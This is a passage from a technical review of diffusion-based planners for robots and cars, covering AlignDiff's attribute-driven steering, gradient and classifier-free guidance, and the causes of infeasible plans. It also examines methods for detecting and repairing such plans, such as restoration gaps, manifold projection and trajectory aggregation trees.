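A customizable planner also has to respond when the user changes the targets. In the Walker demonstration, Dong and colleagues changed the target strengths for speed and torso height every 200 time steps, or about 6.7 seconds of video. They used the dataset to look up the physical speeds and heights that go with each target strength, then compared this reference curve with the robot's actual movement. This is a better check than the area score because the physics engine measures the behavior, although the strength model still determines which physical speed counts as a strength of 0.75.

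According to Dong and colleagues, AlignDiff followed the targets quickly and accurately, while the competitors moved in the right direction but stayed further from them. The evidence is a set of plotted curves from one sequence of targets, with no average error or response time. In the published clips, the competing method also eventually reaches different torso heights but takes much longer. Dong and colleagues found that guidance scales below 1.5 slow the switch between targets, while larger ones speed it up but can produce plans that the robot can't carry out.

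A person adjusted the Walker's attributes while it completed the gap and obstacle tasks, which come from Bisk, a public set of tests for simulated walking robots. Dong and colleagues don't report how many attempts this took or how often it failed, and they don't compare it with a person steering one of the competing methods. A skilled operator can make up for a lot of imprecision by correcting mistakes as they appear. The result is best read as showing that the controls are responsive enough for a person to use.

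### Filling gaps in the recordings

Because the Walker recordings come from 32 agents, some speeds and torso heights rarely occur in them. Dong and colleagues tested whether AlignDiff can produce behavior in these gaps. They drew target strengths evenly between 0 and 1, ran the planner, and recorded the resulting speed or torso height. They then divided the target and outcome scales into equal segments and counted the trajectories in each combination. In the plot of these counts, AlignDiff covers the same regions as the dataset and also fills empty regions between them. Dong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AlignDiff can produce unseen behavior.

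A planner can fill the same gaps without having learned the behaviors in between. Suppose the recordings contain speeds of 1.0 and 1.4 but nothing in between. A planner that switches between the two gaits would average 1.2. Decision Diffuser did something similar when asked for two gaits at once. An imprecise planner that sometimes reaches 1.2 when the target is 1.0 would also put points in the gap. Ruling out these explanations requires checking that speed stays steady within a run and varies little between runs with the same target.

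The plots also show speed and torso height separately, so they can't show whether AlignDiff produces new combinations, such as a fast walk with a very low torso when all the recordings with a low torso are slow.

### Random recordings and fewer labels

Real datasets contain a lot of useless movement. To imitate this, Dong and colleagues retrained every method on versions of the Walker dataset in which random trajectories made up 20% or 50% of the data.

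| Share of random trajectories | Cloning | Sequence modeling | TD learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.338 | 0.455 | 0.634 |
| 20% | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 0.384 |

AlignDiff has the highest area score at every level, and Dong and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust. But with 50% random trajectories, its score also drops the most, by 39%, compared with 33% for TD learning and 6% for cloning. Cloning's score could not fall much because it was already close to that of an agent that ignores requests. With 20% random trajectories, AlignDiff's score drops by 12%, less than the 29% drop for TD learning.

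The other robustness test reduced the number of comparisons available to the strength model. On the Hopper, AlignDiff's area score was 0.628 with 10,000 labels, 0.621 with 2,000 and 0.526 with 500. The labels, for speed and jump height, were scripted, so they contained no disagreement or mistakes. The result may not carry over to humanness, where the strength model becomes less accurate when labels are scarce. Dong and colleagues don't specify which strength model scored the planners that had fewer labels. If each planner was scored by its own strength model, a poor model could have made the drop in performance look smaller than it was.

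### Comparison with Relative Behavioral Attributes

Dong and colleagues also compared AlignDiff with the original *Relative Behavioral Attributes* method, on the Walker with scripted labels. They rebuilt the older method with the 32 agents that had produced the recordings. At each time step, the program collected each agent's proposed action and executed the one with the highest learned reward for the request. This version had an area score of 0.293, compared with 0.445 for the TD learning method, which they consider an improved version of the same idea, and 0.621 for AlignDiff.

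The low score for the first version may partly reflect how Dong and colleagues rebuilt it. According to a note in the original code, which they quote, the program samples complete runs from the available policies. Their version can switch agents at every time step and starts from random states. Both are difficult for agents that behave erratically outside their own style. A version that kept the same agent until the request changed might have done better.

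The difference between 0.445 and 0.621 is more informative, because both methods train on the full dataset and handle new requests without retraining. It still doesn't isolate the benefit of planning, since AlignDiff also has the larger network and selects among candidates using the same model that scores its behavior.

### Tests since publication

At least one other study, by a team that overlaps with AlignDiff's, has reused the area score. *DiffuserLite* (Dong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) speeds up planning by first generating a rough plan of widely spaced states and then filling in only the part just ahead of the robot. It reports that applying this method to AlignDiff increased decisions per second by 560% and lowered the area score by 3.2%. That increase would raise the Walker's original rate of 3.5 actions per second to about 23, which is much closer to real time. *DiffuserLite* is the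 only study that lists AlignDiff as a baseline in Ubukata and colleagues' tables of general planning research, which cover papers up to May 2024.

Petitbois and colleagues don't discuss AlignDiff in their 2026 review of earlier work on behavioral style. A short literature search found no independent replication of AlignDiff, no test of it on a physical robot, and no direct comparison with it from 2025 or 2026.

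## Steering a planner with gradients, and why plans become infeasible

AlignDiff learns its attributes during training, so adding one means training the planner further. Classifier guidance instead leaves the planner unchanged and adds the gradient of a separate scoring function to each denoising step, so a user can steer an existing planner by writing or training a new scoring function. But the gradient can also push a plan toward movements that no robot could make.

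### Adding a score to each denoising step

Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced classifier guidance for images in 2021. It relies on the same form of Bayes' rule as classifier-free guidance. Rearranged for a label $y$ at noise level $i$, the rule gives

$$\nabla\log p_i(\tau^i\mid y)=\nabla\log p_i(\tau^i)+\nabla\log p_i(y\mid\tau^i)$$

The noise predictor already supplies the first term on the right. The second comes from a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a noisy trajectory has the label.

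Janner and colleagues convert the return, which is a number, into a label for Diffuser. They give each time step an imaginary yes/no label for whether the behavior is optimal, and they set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or negative, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures that without changing any gradient. The probability that all the labels are "yes" is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is the sum of the rewards, which is the return $J(\tau)$, so steering toward optimal behavior means following the gradient of the return.

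One denoising step draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Multiply this curve by $e^{aJ}$, where $a$ is the guidance scale, and approximate $J$ near $\mu$ by a straight line. The result is a bell curve of the same width whose mean has moved to

$$\mu+a\,\sigma_i^2\,\nabla J(\mu)$$

Diffuser steers a plan by adding one operation to each denoising step. After computing the mean of the next, less noisy trajectory, it moves that mean along the gradient of a return predictor, then adds fresh noise and overwrites the first state as usual. The return predictor is built like the first half of the noise predictor, with a final layer that outputs a single number, and is trained on noisy versions of the recorded trajectories. The shift is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so it is largest while the plan is mostly noise and shrinks as the noise is removed.

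With this guidance, Diffuser averaged 77.5 over nine locomotion datasets, almost the same as the 77.6 for CQL, an algorithm that has to train separately for each reward. (Ajay and colleagues quote a slightly lower average for Diffuser, 75.3.)

### Attaching a new score to a finished planner

Janner and colleagues tested how well one trained model works with new scores in the block-stacking tasks that Ajay and colleagues later used for Decision Diffuser. When the task was to build the tallest possible tower, the model ran without guidance and scored 58.7 out of 100. When the blocks had to be in a particular order, they guided the same model with the sum of two scores' gradients. One score came from a classifier that recognizes when block A is on top of block B. The other came from a formula that rewards contact between the arm and block A during the first half of the plan. With this guidance,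 Diffuser achieved the results given in the earlier comparison, 45.6 for stacking and 58.9 for rearranging. Two offline reinforcement learning methods trained with goals as an input scored 0 on both.

The same approach could add a human-judged attribute, such as gracefulness, to a finished planner. It would still take comparisons from people and a new strength model, but no further training for the planner. If $\hat v(\tau)$ is the strength of gracefulness in a trajectory and $v$ is the requested strength, the score could be

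$$J(\tau)=-\left(v-\hat v(\tau)\right)^2$$

Steering with the gradient of the squared distance between a plan's attribute strength and the target raises the strength when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. AlignDiff already computes this distance, but only to choose among finished plans. A strength model trained on clean recordings can't reliably score half-denoised trajectories, so it would have to either train on noisy ones too or score an estimate of the clean trajectory.

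### Speed and comfort in a driving planner

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, took the second route. Their planner runs about 20 times per second, each time generating the next eight seconds of movement for a car and up to ten of its neighbors. They trained it on a million scenarios from nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving. A plan contains only positions and headings, and a separate controller makes the car follow them.

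The user steers this planner with hand-written formulas called energies, which are scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better. One energy compares the car's average speed with a target range. Another penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, once it exceeds a limit. Two more penalize getting close to other vehicles and leaving the lane. At each denoising step, the program estimates the clean trajectory, $\hat\tau^0$, computes its energy, and backpropagates the gradient to the noisy trajectory. This requires no additional network, and users can combine energies at run time.

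Zheng and colleagues tested speed guidance with a target range of 10 to 14 meters per second. They hid the lanes' speed limits so that only the guidance could raise the car's speed. The guided car drove faster than the unguided one, stayed close to the target range, and changed speed smoothly. In another test, comfort guidance reduced jerk while collision guidance was also active.

These results are plots of individual cases. The planner had the best score among learned planners on most of the nuPlan benchmarks, but the tables don't include it with speed or comfort guidance. The tables therefore can't show how often a guided car misses its target speed, or whether guidance makes it less safe. Comfort would have been a good attribute to measure. On a second dataset, from a delivery vehicle, the planner had the highest overall score (92.08), but its comfort score of 94 was lower than those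 of the four other learned planners tested without post-processing.

The published formulas also need some care. The comfort energy is printed so that it is zero when jerk exceeds the limit and positive when jerk stays below it. Lowering that energy would make the ride rougher. Since the plotted jerk fell, the program presumably uses the correct version. The speed energy is printed as

$$\max(\bar v-v_{\text{low}},\,0)^2+\max(v_{\text{high}}-\bar v,\,0)^2$$

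where $\bar v$ is the average speed. This formula penalizes speeds inside the range as well. With limits of 10 and 14, it is smallest at 12, so it works as a request for the midpoint.

### Pushing too hard

Guidance aims to sample from $p(\tau)\,e^{aJ(\tau)}$, so a plan with zero probability under $p(\tau)$ still has zero probability at any guidance scale. If the recordings contain only real movements and the model has learned their distribution perfectly, this rules out a plan that passes through a wall. An infeasible plan therefore requires an error in the model of plausible behavior, the guidance or the score. A large scale makes all of these errors more harmful.

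Suppose speeds in the data follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the score is simply the speed $x$. Multiplying the curve by $e^{ax}$ leaves its width unchanged and moves its mean to

$$1.0+0.2^2\,a=1.0+0.04\,a$$

A scale of 5 gives an average speed of 1.2, which is common in the data. A scale of 25 gives 2.0, which is five standard deviations above the mean. Only about one window in 3.5 million would be that fast, so a dataset of 100,000 windows would probably contain none. The noise predictor still produces an output for trajectories at this speed, but its training hasn't tested that output.

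A learned model also assigns a small probability to defective plans. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw, such as a skip forward between two states, that makes the robot appear to move at a speed of 2.0. The share of defective plans rises to about 90 in a million with $a=5$ and to 21% with $a=25$. This fivefold increase in the scale makes defective plans more than 2,000 times as common because the scale is in an exponent.

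A score that aims for a target is safer than one that always asks for more. If the score is $-(x-1.4)^2$, the mean speed becomes

$$\frac{25\times1.0+2a\times1.4}{25+2a}$$

where 25 is $1/0.2^2$. The mean is 1.2 for $a=12.5$ and 1.36 for $a=112.5$, and it never exceeds 1.4. Attribute requests have this form. Since strengths of 0 and 1 are the extremes of the dataset, a request for a single attribute always lies within the recorded range, although few recordings may be near it. A combination of attributes may not occur in the data at all.

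Even a target score can overshoot if the steps are too large, because the straight-line approximation holds only near $\mu$. For this score, one step moves the speed by $2a\sigma_i^2$ times its distance from the target. If $2a\sigma_i^2$ is 3, a plan that is 0.1 too slow becomes 0.2 too fast before denoising can correct it.

No single value of the scale is safe in every setting. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for almost all their tasks but needed 0.0001 for one Hopper dataset. They had to reduce it to 0.001 when they shortened plans to four time steps for another simulated runner. The right value also depends on the units of the score, since multiplying all rewards by ten makes the push ten times as strong. Someone who attaches a new attribute to a planner would therefore have to tune the scale again.

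### Guidance that is wrong while the plan is noisy

Even the most accurate possible return predictor can push a trajectory in the wrong direction, because a noisy trajectory could turn into many different clean ones and the guidance has to combine their scores into one number. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out the correct combination.

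Start from the distribution of clean trajectories that guidance aims for, $p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}$, with any guidance scale included in $J$. Adding noise to trajectories from this distribution gives, at noise level $i$,

$$\tilde p_i(\tau^i)\;\propto\;\int q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}\,d\tau^0\;=\;p_i(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\right]$$

where $q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)$ is the probability of reaching $\tau^i$ by adding noise to $\tau^0$. The expectation covers all the clean trajectories that could lie behind the noisy one. The correct guidance is therefore the gradient of

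$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\right]$$

Diffuser trains its return predictor to minimize squared error, so at best the predictor learns the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0)\mid\tau^i]$. The two agree only when no uncertainty remains about the score.

The difference can be large. Suppose a noisy plan will end with a score of 4 with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The correct quantity is $\log(1-p+p\,e^4)$, but the regression predictor gives $4p$. Guidance depends on how steeply each rises with $p$.

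| Probability of the good outcome | Correct slope | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 |

The regression predictor's push is about nine times too weak when the good outcome is unlikely ($p=0.01$), but twice as strong as it should be when the outcome is as likely as not ($p=0.5$). Raising the guidance scale can't fix both, because the factor of 8.7 that corrects the slope at $p=0.01$ makes the push 18 times too strong at $p=0.5$. This is a particular problem for customization, because a rare request starts with a small $p$. A user who raises the scale until the plan changes may get far too strong a push once the plan begins to fit the request.

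Zheng and colleagues' method has a different flaw. The estimate $\hat\tau^0$ is the average of the possible clean trajectories, and scoring that average isn't the same as averaging the trajectories' scores. Suppose the target speed is 1.0 and a noisy plan could still become either a slow plan with speed 0.5 or a fast one with speed 1.5. Both miss the target by the same amount, so exact guidance would favor neither. But if the fast plan has a probability of 80%, the estimate has a speed of 1.3, and its gradient pushes the noisy plan back toward equal odds of becoming slow or fast, where the average speed is exactly 1.0. If the guidance is strong enough, the finished plan may mix parts of the slow and fast gaits in a way that no body can perform.

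A true classifier doesn't have this problem in principle. It learns the probability that a noisy trajectory has a label, which is the average of the probabilities for the clean trajectories that could have produced it. On images, Lu, Chen and colleagues found that classifier guidance and their own exact method gave nearly the same quality. So the error comes from treating a regression predictor as a classifier. One could divide an attribute's strength into levels, as AlignDiff does with its tokens, and train a classifier to predict the level from noisy trajectories.

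For scores that can't be turned into labels, Lu, Chen and colleagues compute $e^{J}$ for each of several recorded examples and divide by the total so that the values add up to one. They then train a network to predict these values from noisy versions of the examples alone. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the network's gradient is the correct guidance. In a two-dimensional toy problem, this method matched the intended distribution better than the older methods, especially when guidance was strong.

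Evidence from robots is less direct. A diffusion policy with this guidance averaged 86.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, and did well in AntMaze, averaging 78.3. The gap with Diffuser can't be credited to exact guidance alone, because the policy generates single actions and uses a network that estimates future reward for each action, while Diffuser plans whole trajectories.

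Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, identify inexact guidance as the main cause of infeasible plans. Their argument is geometric. A plan with many time steps consists of hundreds of numbers, but real movements can vary in far fewer ways, so the recordings occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible arrays. A push in a slightly wrong direction almost always leads off this surface. They prove that for some noisy trajectory, the difference between the correct gradient and the regression gradient has a length of at least

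$$\frac{c\,\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Making a plan four times as long doubles this bound.

The theorem shows that such a trajectory exists, and its proof uses one where the errors line up with the noise. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference for a typical plan. Guidance can't be the only source of failure, since Diffuser scored just 58.7 on block stacking without it. That score measures finished towers rather than feasible plans, so some failures may have causes other than infeasible plans, such as a clumsy grip. As a remedy, Lee and Choi project each guided plan back toward similar recordings.

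### Errors in the scorer

Diffuser has no separate dynamics model whose errors an optimizer could exploit, but its return predictor is also a learned network. The predictor trains on noisy versions of recorded trajectories, so it is less reliable on others. Guidance moves the plan in whatever direction raises the predicted return, whether or not the behavior improves.

A scorer's small errors can add up quickly over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 32 time steps with 20 numbers each, and the scorer overstates or understates the effect of every number by 0.01 per unit. If all 640 numbers change by 0.1 in random directions, most of the errors cancel and the score is off by about 0.025. If every number changes in the direction that its error favors, the errors alone raise the score by $640\times0.1\times0.01=0.64$, which would look like a large improvement on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradients push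 the plan in those directions. Ordinary recordings don't vary that way, so testing the scorer on them would hardly reveal the problem.

The noise predictor limits this kind of exploitation by pulling the plan back toward the data at every step, which plain optimization of a learned score does not do. This protection weakens as the guidance scale grows. Averaging several scorers also helps if their errors differ, and AlignDiff averages three. AlignDiff is also less vulnerable because it uses its strength model only to choose among finished plans. Choosing the best of a few candidates still favors plans that the model overrates, but the planner generated all of them, and none was adjusted to raise the model's score.

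It is unclear how often scorer errors ruin a diffusion planner's plans. Janner and colleagues report the returns that Diffuser achieved but don't compare them with the predicted returns for the same plans. If the predicted returns were much higher than the achieved ones, and the gap grew with the guidance scale, that would be good evidence that the planner was exploiting the scorer's errors.

A hand-written formula has no training errors, but it measures only what its author thought to include. When Zheng and colleagues used collision guidance alone, the car drove off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. The plan was physically feasible, but nobody would have wanted it. The planner had learned from real drivers, who rarely leave the road, but the collision guidance was strong enough to override that training. Adding the energy that penalizes leaving the lane kept the car on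 the road.

Zheng and colleagues also advise writing such formulas so that their gradients are smooth, similar in size across situations, and act only when needed, such as when a collision is near. To control speed, they recommend guiding the length of the path instead of the speed itself. This makes sense for a plan made of positions, because speed depends on small differences between neighboring positions, and a formula that acts on those differences can easily make the path jagged.

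### Classifier-free guidance has similar problems

Classifier-free guidance has no separate scorer whose errors a gradient could exploit, but it can still push too hard, and it is inexact. The correct guidance for $p(\tau)\,p(y\mid\tau)^{\omega}$ depends on the average of $p(y\mid\tau^0)^{\omega}$ over the possible clean trajectories. Classifier-free guidance instead takes the gradient for the average of $p(y\mid\tau^0)$ and multiplies it by $\omega$, which gives the same result only when $\omega=1$.

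For example, AlignDiff's strength model assigns each finished trajectory one definite level per attribute, so the probability that the trajectory has the requested level is either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the target distribution for every $\omega$ is the recordings that match the request, and $\omega=1$ already aims for it. AlignDiff's weight of 2.5 pushes noisy plans two and a half times as hard as this target requires. The extra push may help if the network responds too weakly to the request, but it also favors plans unlike any of the matching recordings.

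In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of increasing the scale. They trained a diffusion policy on 566 demonstrations in which people used virtual reality to control a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen has seven tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, and each demonstration covers four of them. The policy generates each action from the two latest observations. They hid the observations in a tenth of the training examples so that the network also learned the unconditioned prediction. They then ran the policy with different values of $w$, where $\omega=1+w$. The figures are averages over three training runs with 100 trials each.

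| Scale $w$ | Completed four tasks | Turned on the bottom burner first | Did something else first or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 61% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 45% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |

People chose the bottom burner first in only 10.1% of the demonstrations. Stronger guidance made this choice more common but eventually made the policy almost useless. A mild scale of $w=1$ raised the share of bottom-burner starts from 7.3% to 12.7% with little harm to completion.

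Pearce and colleagues explain the pattern with a small example. In each recording, an agent passes through three states. It always goes straight, except at one junction, where it turns right in 10% of the recordings. Right turns therefore make up one in 30 of all actions and are three times as common at the junction as overall, while going straight is slightly less common there (90% against 96.7%). Guidance multiplies the probability of each action at the junction by the $w$th power of the ratio between its frequency there and its overall frequency. After normalization, the probability of a right turn rises from 10% to 39% at $w=1.5$ and to 92% at $w=4$. Strong guidance thus makes the agent turn right most of the time, though few recordings do, because right turns are more specific to the junction.

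In Pearce and colleagues' experiment, guidance exaggerates the effect of the observation. AlignDiff fixes the current state in every plan and exaggerates the effect of the user's request, which is closer to how image generators treat a text prompt. The kitchen results therefore don't transfer directly, and Pearce and colleagues limit their advice to guidance on observations. But the same mechanism can also affect attributes. Suppose 90% of the recordings with a very low torso show a careful crouch that also occurs at other heights, while 10% show a lunge that occurs only at that height. Someone who asks for a low torso would get the lunge more than 10% of the time, because the lunge is more distinctive of that height.

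Pearce and colleagues also tried sampling methods that move actions toward more probable ones. One repeats the last denoising step eight more times. With the same network design as in the guidance test, this raised the share of trials with four completed tasks from 68% to 77%. Another draws 100 actions and executes the one in the most crowded region, which raised the share to 79% but reproduced the variety of human task sequences less faithfully. Staying close to common behavior makes a policy more reliable, but a user who asks for something unusual needs the policy to depart from common behavior.

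AlignDiff's guidance scale involves a similar trade-off between switching quickly to a new request and producing plans the robot can carry out. Dong and colleagues describe this trade-off only qualitatively, so it is unclear how quickly the risk of infeasible plans grows above their scale of $w=1.5$. Pearce and colleagues' table suggests that a policy can deteriorate slowly over a wide range of scales and then collapse, but the scale at which it collapses will depend on the data and what the guidance acts on.

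### Unfamiliar plans and impossible plans

A trajectory is out-of-distribution if the training data make it improbable, and infeasible if the real dynamics can't produce it. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. Diffuser's V-shaped paths were unlike the straight paths it had trained on, yet an agent could follow them. A walk that is faster and lower than any recorded walk may also be feasible, and may be what the user wants.

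Conversely, a plan can be impossible even when it is very close to the data. If recorded paths run along both sides of a thin wall, a plan that crosses the wall stays within a few centimeters of a real path. A plan in which the Walker's foot slides along the ground while carrying its weight can consist entirely of ordinary poses, with the error visible only in the transitions between them. A score for how familiar a plan looks could therefore reject good plans and accept bad ones.

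Strong guidance mainly produces unfamiliar plans because it shifts the whole distribution of plans toward its edge. Guidance that holds a plan between two gaits or two routes is more likely to produce an impossible mixture of familiar plans. Lowering the guidance scale helps when guidance is too strong, but it doesn't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

Both kinds of plan cause problems when executed. Agents such as the Walker execute only the first action of each plan and never reach an impossible jump later in it, but that first action may still be a poor choice because the planner chose it as part of a future that can't happen. An unfamiliar plan, even a feasible one, takes the robot into states that the recordings hardly cover, and the next plan starts from there. Zheng and colleagues protected their planner against this by slightly shifting the car's starting state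 during training and adding a smooth, physically possible path back to the recorded route. Without this step, the planner's score on one nuPlan benchmark fell from 89.19 to 76.53.

A feasible plan can also fail because the robot doesn't follow it accurately. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the planner outputs positions and a separate controller drives the car along them. They report a gap between the planned positions and the resulting driving, which can matter when a maneuver requires sharp changes of direction. Someone watching the car couldn't tell whether the plan or the controller caused the failure.

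Most of these experiments measure task success or return, which doesn't distinguish infeasible plans from unwanted plans or poor execution. Pearce and colleagues' figures come closest to showing how failures increase with guidance, but their policy doesn't generate future states, so there is no plan to check. Measuring how often plans are infeasible requires testing each one against the real dynamics or a simulator, for instance by checking whether any action leads from each planned state to the next. The count of feasible plans for the legged-locomotion planner, which sometimes found no feasible candidate among its samples, covers only one maneuver and doesn't show how feasibility changes with the strength of an attribute request.

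## Detecting, repairing and preventing infeasible plans

A planner can avoid executing an infeasible plan if the problem is detected in time, and it can sometimes correct a plan during denoising. Most of the methods below are added to a trained planner, usually Diffuser, without changing its weights.

### Testing a plan by adding noise and removing it

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, propose a test that needs no map of the walls and no model of the dynamics. It takes a finished plan as input:

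1. Add a large amount of noise to the plan.
2. Remove the noise with the planner's own denoising procedure.
3. Measure the distance between the original plan and the restored one, and average it over several rounds of fresh noise.

This average is the restoration gap:

$$\text{gap}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\tau-\text{restore}(\text{perturb}(\tau))\|\,\right]$$

To test a plan, the method adds noise to it, denoises it, and measures the gap between the original and the result. The plan counts as infeasible if the gap exceeds a threshold. Noise hides the plan's details, and denoising fills them in with details that are likely given the recordings. A plan made of familiar pieces should therefore come back almost unchanged. If a plan crosses a wall, denoising will probably route it around the wall, which produces a large gap.

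However, the gap measures how unusual a plan is, and only indirectly whether it is possible. Suppose speeds in the data follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the test adds noise with standard deviation 0.4. For a plan with speed $x$, the test returns a speed of $1.0+0.2\,(x-1.0)$ on average. A plan with speed 1.0 has a gap of about 0.16, which comes entirely from the test's randomness. A plan with speed 1.8 is returned at about 1.16, so its gap is about 0.64, four times as large, whether or not the robot can run at 1.8.

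To check the test, Lee and colleagues sorted Diffuser's plans for a large maze into those that cross walls and those that don't. The gap separated the two groups better than two measures of distance from the recordings, and better than a network trained to tell real plans from generated ones. They reported the result as plots without error rates and ran this check only in the maze. For other tasks, they show examples of plans with large gaps, such as plans in which a robot arm jumps to a new position or grasps a block from underneath other blocks.

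They also prove that a suitable threshold keeps the rates of both errors, rejecting good plans and accepting bad ones, below $2\delta$. The proof assumes that the score (the gradient of the log density) has a length of at most $C$ for every good plan and at least $C+\Delta$ for every bad one, where

$$\Delta\ge\frac{2\sqrt d+2\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $\sigma$ is the size of the added noise. A plan for the large maze has 384 time steps with 6 numbers each, so $d=2{,}304$. For error rates below 2%, $\Delta$ must be at least $196/\sigma$. Noise of this size normally produces a score with a length of about $48/\sigma$, so the theorem assumes from the start that good and bad plans differ by four times that length.

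The proof has two other weaknesses. It adds up the lengths of the scores at different noise levels, which is valid only if they all point in the same direction. It also allows any threshold above a certain value, although a threshold that is too high would accept every bad plan.

### Guiding a plan toward a smaller gap

Measuring the gap means denoising the plan several times, which takes too long to repeat at every denoising step. Lee and colleagues therefore train a network, the gap predictor $G$, to estimate it. They first generated 500,000 plans with Diffuser, which took 30 to 50 hours on one graphics processor, and then trained the predictor for another 5 to 8 hours. At run time, the guidance combines two gradients:

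$$\nabla J(\tau^i)-\beta\,\nabla G(\tau^i,i)$$

The first term raises the predicted return $J$, the second lowers the predicted gap, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

The gap predictor is also a learned scorer, so guidance can exploit its errors too. A second version of the method tries to prevent this. It computes how much each transition contributes to the predicted gap and penalizes abrupt differences in contribution between neighboring transitions. In the large maze, the penalty raised the score from 135.4 to 143.9. The contributions can also show a user where a plan goes wrong. In the published examples, they highlight the step that crosses a wall or knocks over a tower of blocks.

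With the penalty, the method raised Diffuser's score from 53.3 to 65.3 when the task was to build a tall tower, and from 44.3 to 56.7 when the blocks had to be in a given order. On nine locomotion datasets, the average rose from 75.3 to 81.6, but three of them account for nearly all of the gain. The baseline is also uncertain, because for one of those three, Lee and colleagues report a score of 58.5 for unmodified Diffuser, while Feng and colleagues quote 74.3 from the same original paper. With Feng and colleagues' baseline figures, the average gain falls from 6.3 points to 4.1.

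Lee and colleagues chose the strength of each gradient separately for almost every dataset by running 10 to 15 test episodes per setting.

### Projecting a plan onto similar recordings

Local Manifold Approximation and Projection, the remedy that Lee and Choi propose for inexact guidance, needs no further training, but the recordings must be available at run time. After a guided denoising step, it does the following:

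1. Estimate the clean plan from the current noisy one.
2. Find the 5 to 20 recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate.
3. Add noise to them, to match the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99% of the variation among these noisy neighbors.
5. Keep only the part of the plan that lies along those directions.

The output is a corrected noisy plan, which goes into the next denoising step. The search and the analysis add computation. Lee and Choi use an approximate search that covers only the most relevant clusters of recordings.

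They counted wall crossings in the large maze for random start-goal pairs. They describe the count both as the share of plans that cross a wall and as the share of pairs with at least one sampled plan that does. The second description fits the figures better, because the share of bad plans should not rise as the planner samples more plans. The last column shows a planner whose guidance approximates the walls with spheres and penalizes positions inside them.

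| Plans sampled per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with projection | Diffuser with wall penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% | 61% |

With projection, the share hardly rises between 10 and 30 plans. This suggests that almost all the remaining failures are in about a third of the pairs, where plans cross a wall fairly often. Projection therefore seems to fix only the easier cases.

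The method's geometry may explain this. If one neighbor passes to the left of a pillar and another to the right, their average runs through it. That average lies within the directions the neighbors span, so projection leaves it unchanged.

Lee and Choi also tested plans against the environment's actual dynamics, which few studies do. They ran the planned actions for simulated walking robots in the simulator and measured the squared difference between the resulting states and the planned ones. Projection reduced this error on all nine datasets, by 8% to 39%. Lee and Choi don't say how large an error makes a plan impossible to follow, so the result shows that plans became more accurate but not how many became feasible.

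Lee and Choi found that projecting at every denoising step was unnecessary and that projecting only in the middle and later stages could improve results. They suggest this is because early estimates of the clean plan lean toward common features. Another possible reason is that projection removes noise that the noise predictor was trained to handle. A plan for the large maze has 1,536 entries, but 20 neighbors span at most 20 directions, so projection removes about 99% of the random noise in a half-denoised plan. This does the most damage early on, when the plan is mostly noise.

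### Letting many plans vote

Feng and colleagues combine a batch of finished sampled plans in a Trajectory Aggregation Tree, which outputs the next action. The method does not change the denoising process.

1. Start the tree with the current state.
2. Add each plan as a branch. Follow an existing branch as long as its states nearly match those of the plan, and start a new branch where they diverge.
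3. Give each state on the plan's path a weight, which is slightly smaller for states further ahead.
4. Choose the next state with the largest total weight and execute the action that leads there.
5. Delete the other branches and keep the rest of the tree for the next decision, so that earlier plans still count.

Defective plans should lose the vote if they are rare or differ from one another. In one maze example, 5 of Diffuser's 64 plans crossed walls, and the tree filtered out all 5. The tree adds less than 5% to planning time and uses about 17 megabytes of memory.

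The theoretical argument treats the decision as a majority vote. If each of $n$ plans is defective with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least half are defective is approximately

$$\Phi(-z),\qquad z=\sqrt n\;\frac{0.5-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\Phi(-z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. With $\varepsilon=0.35$ and 49 plans, about the average number behind each decision in one of their tests, the chance is 1.4%.

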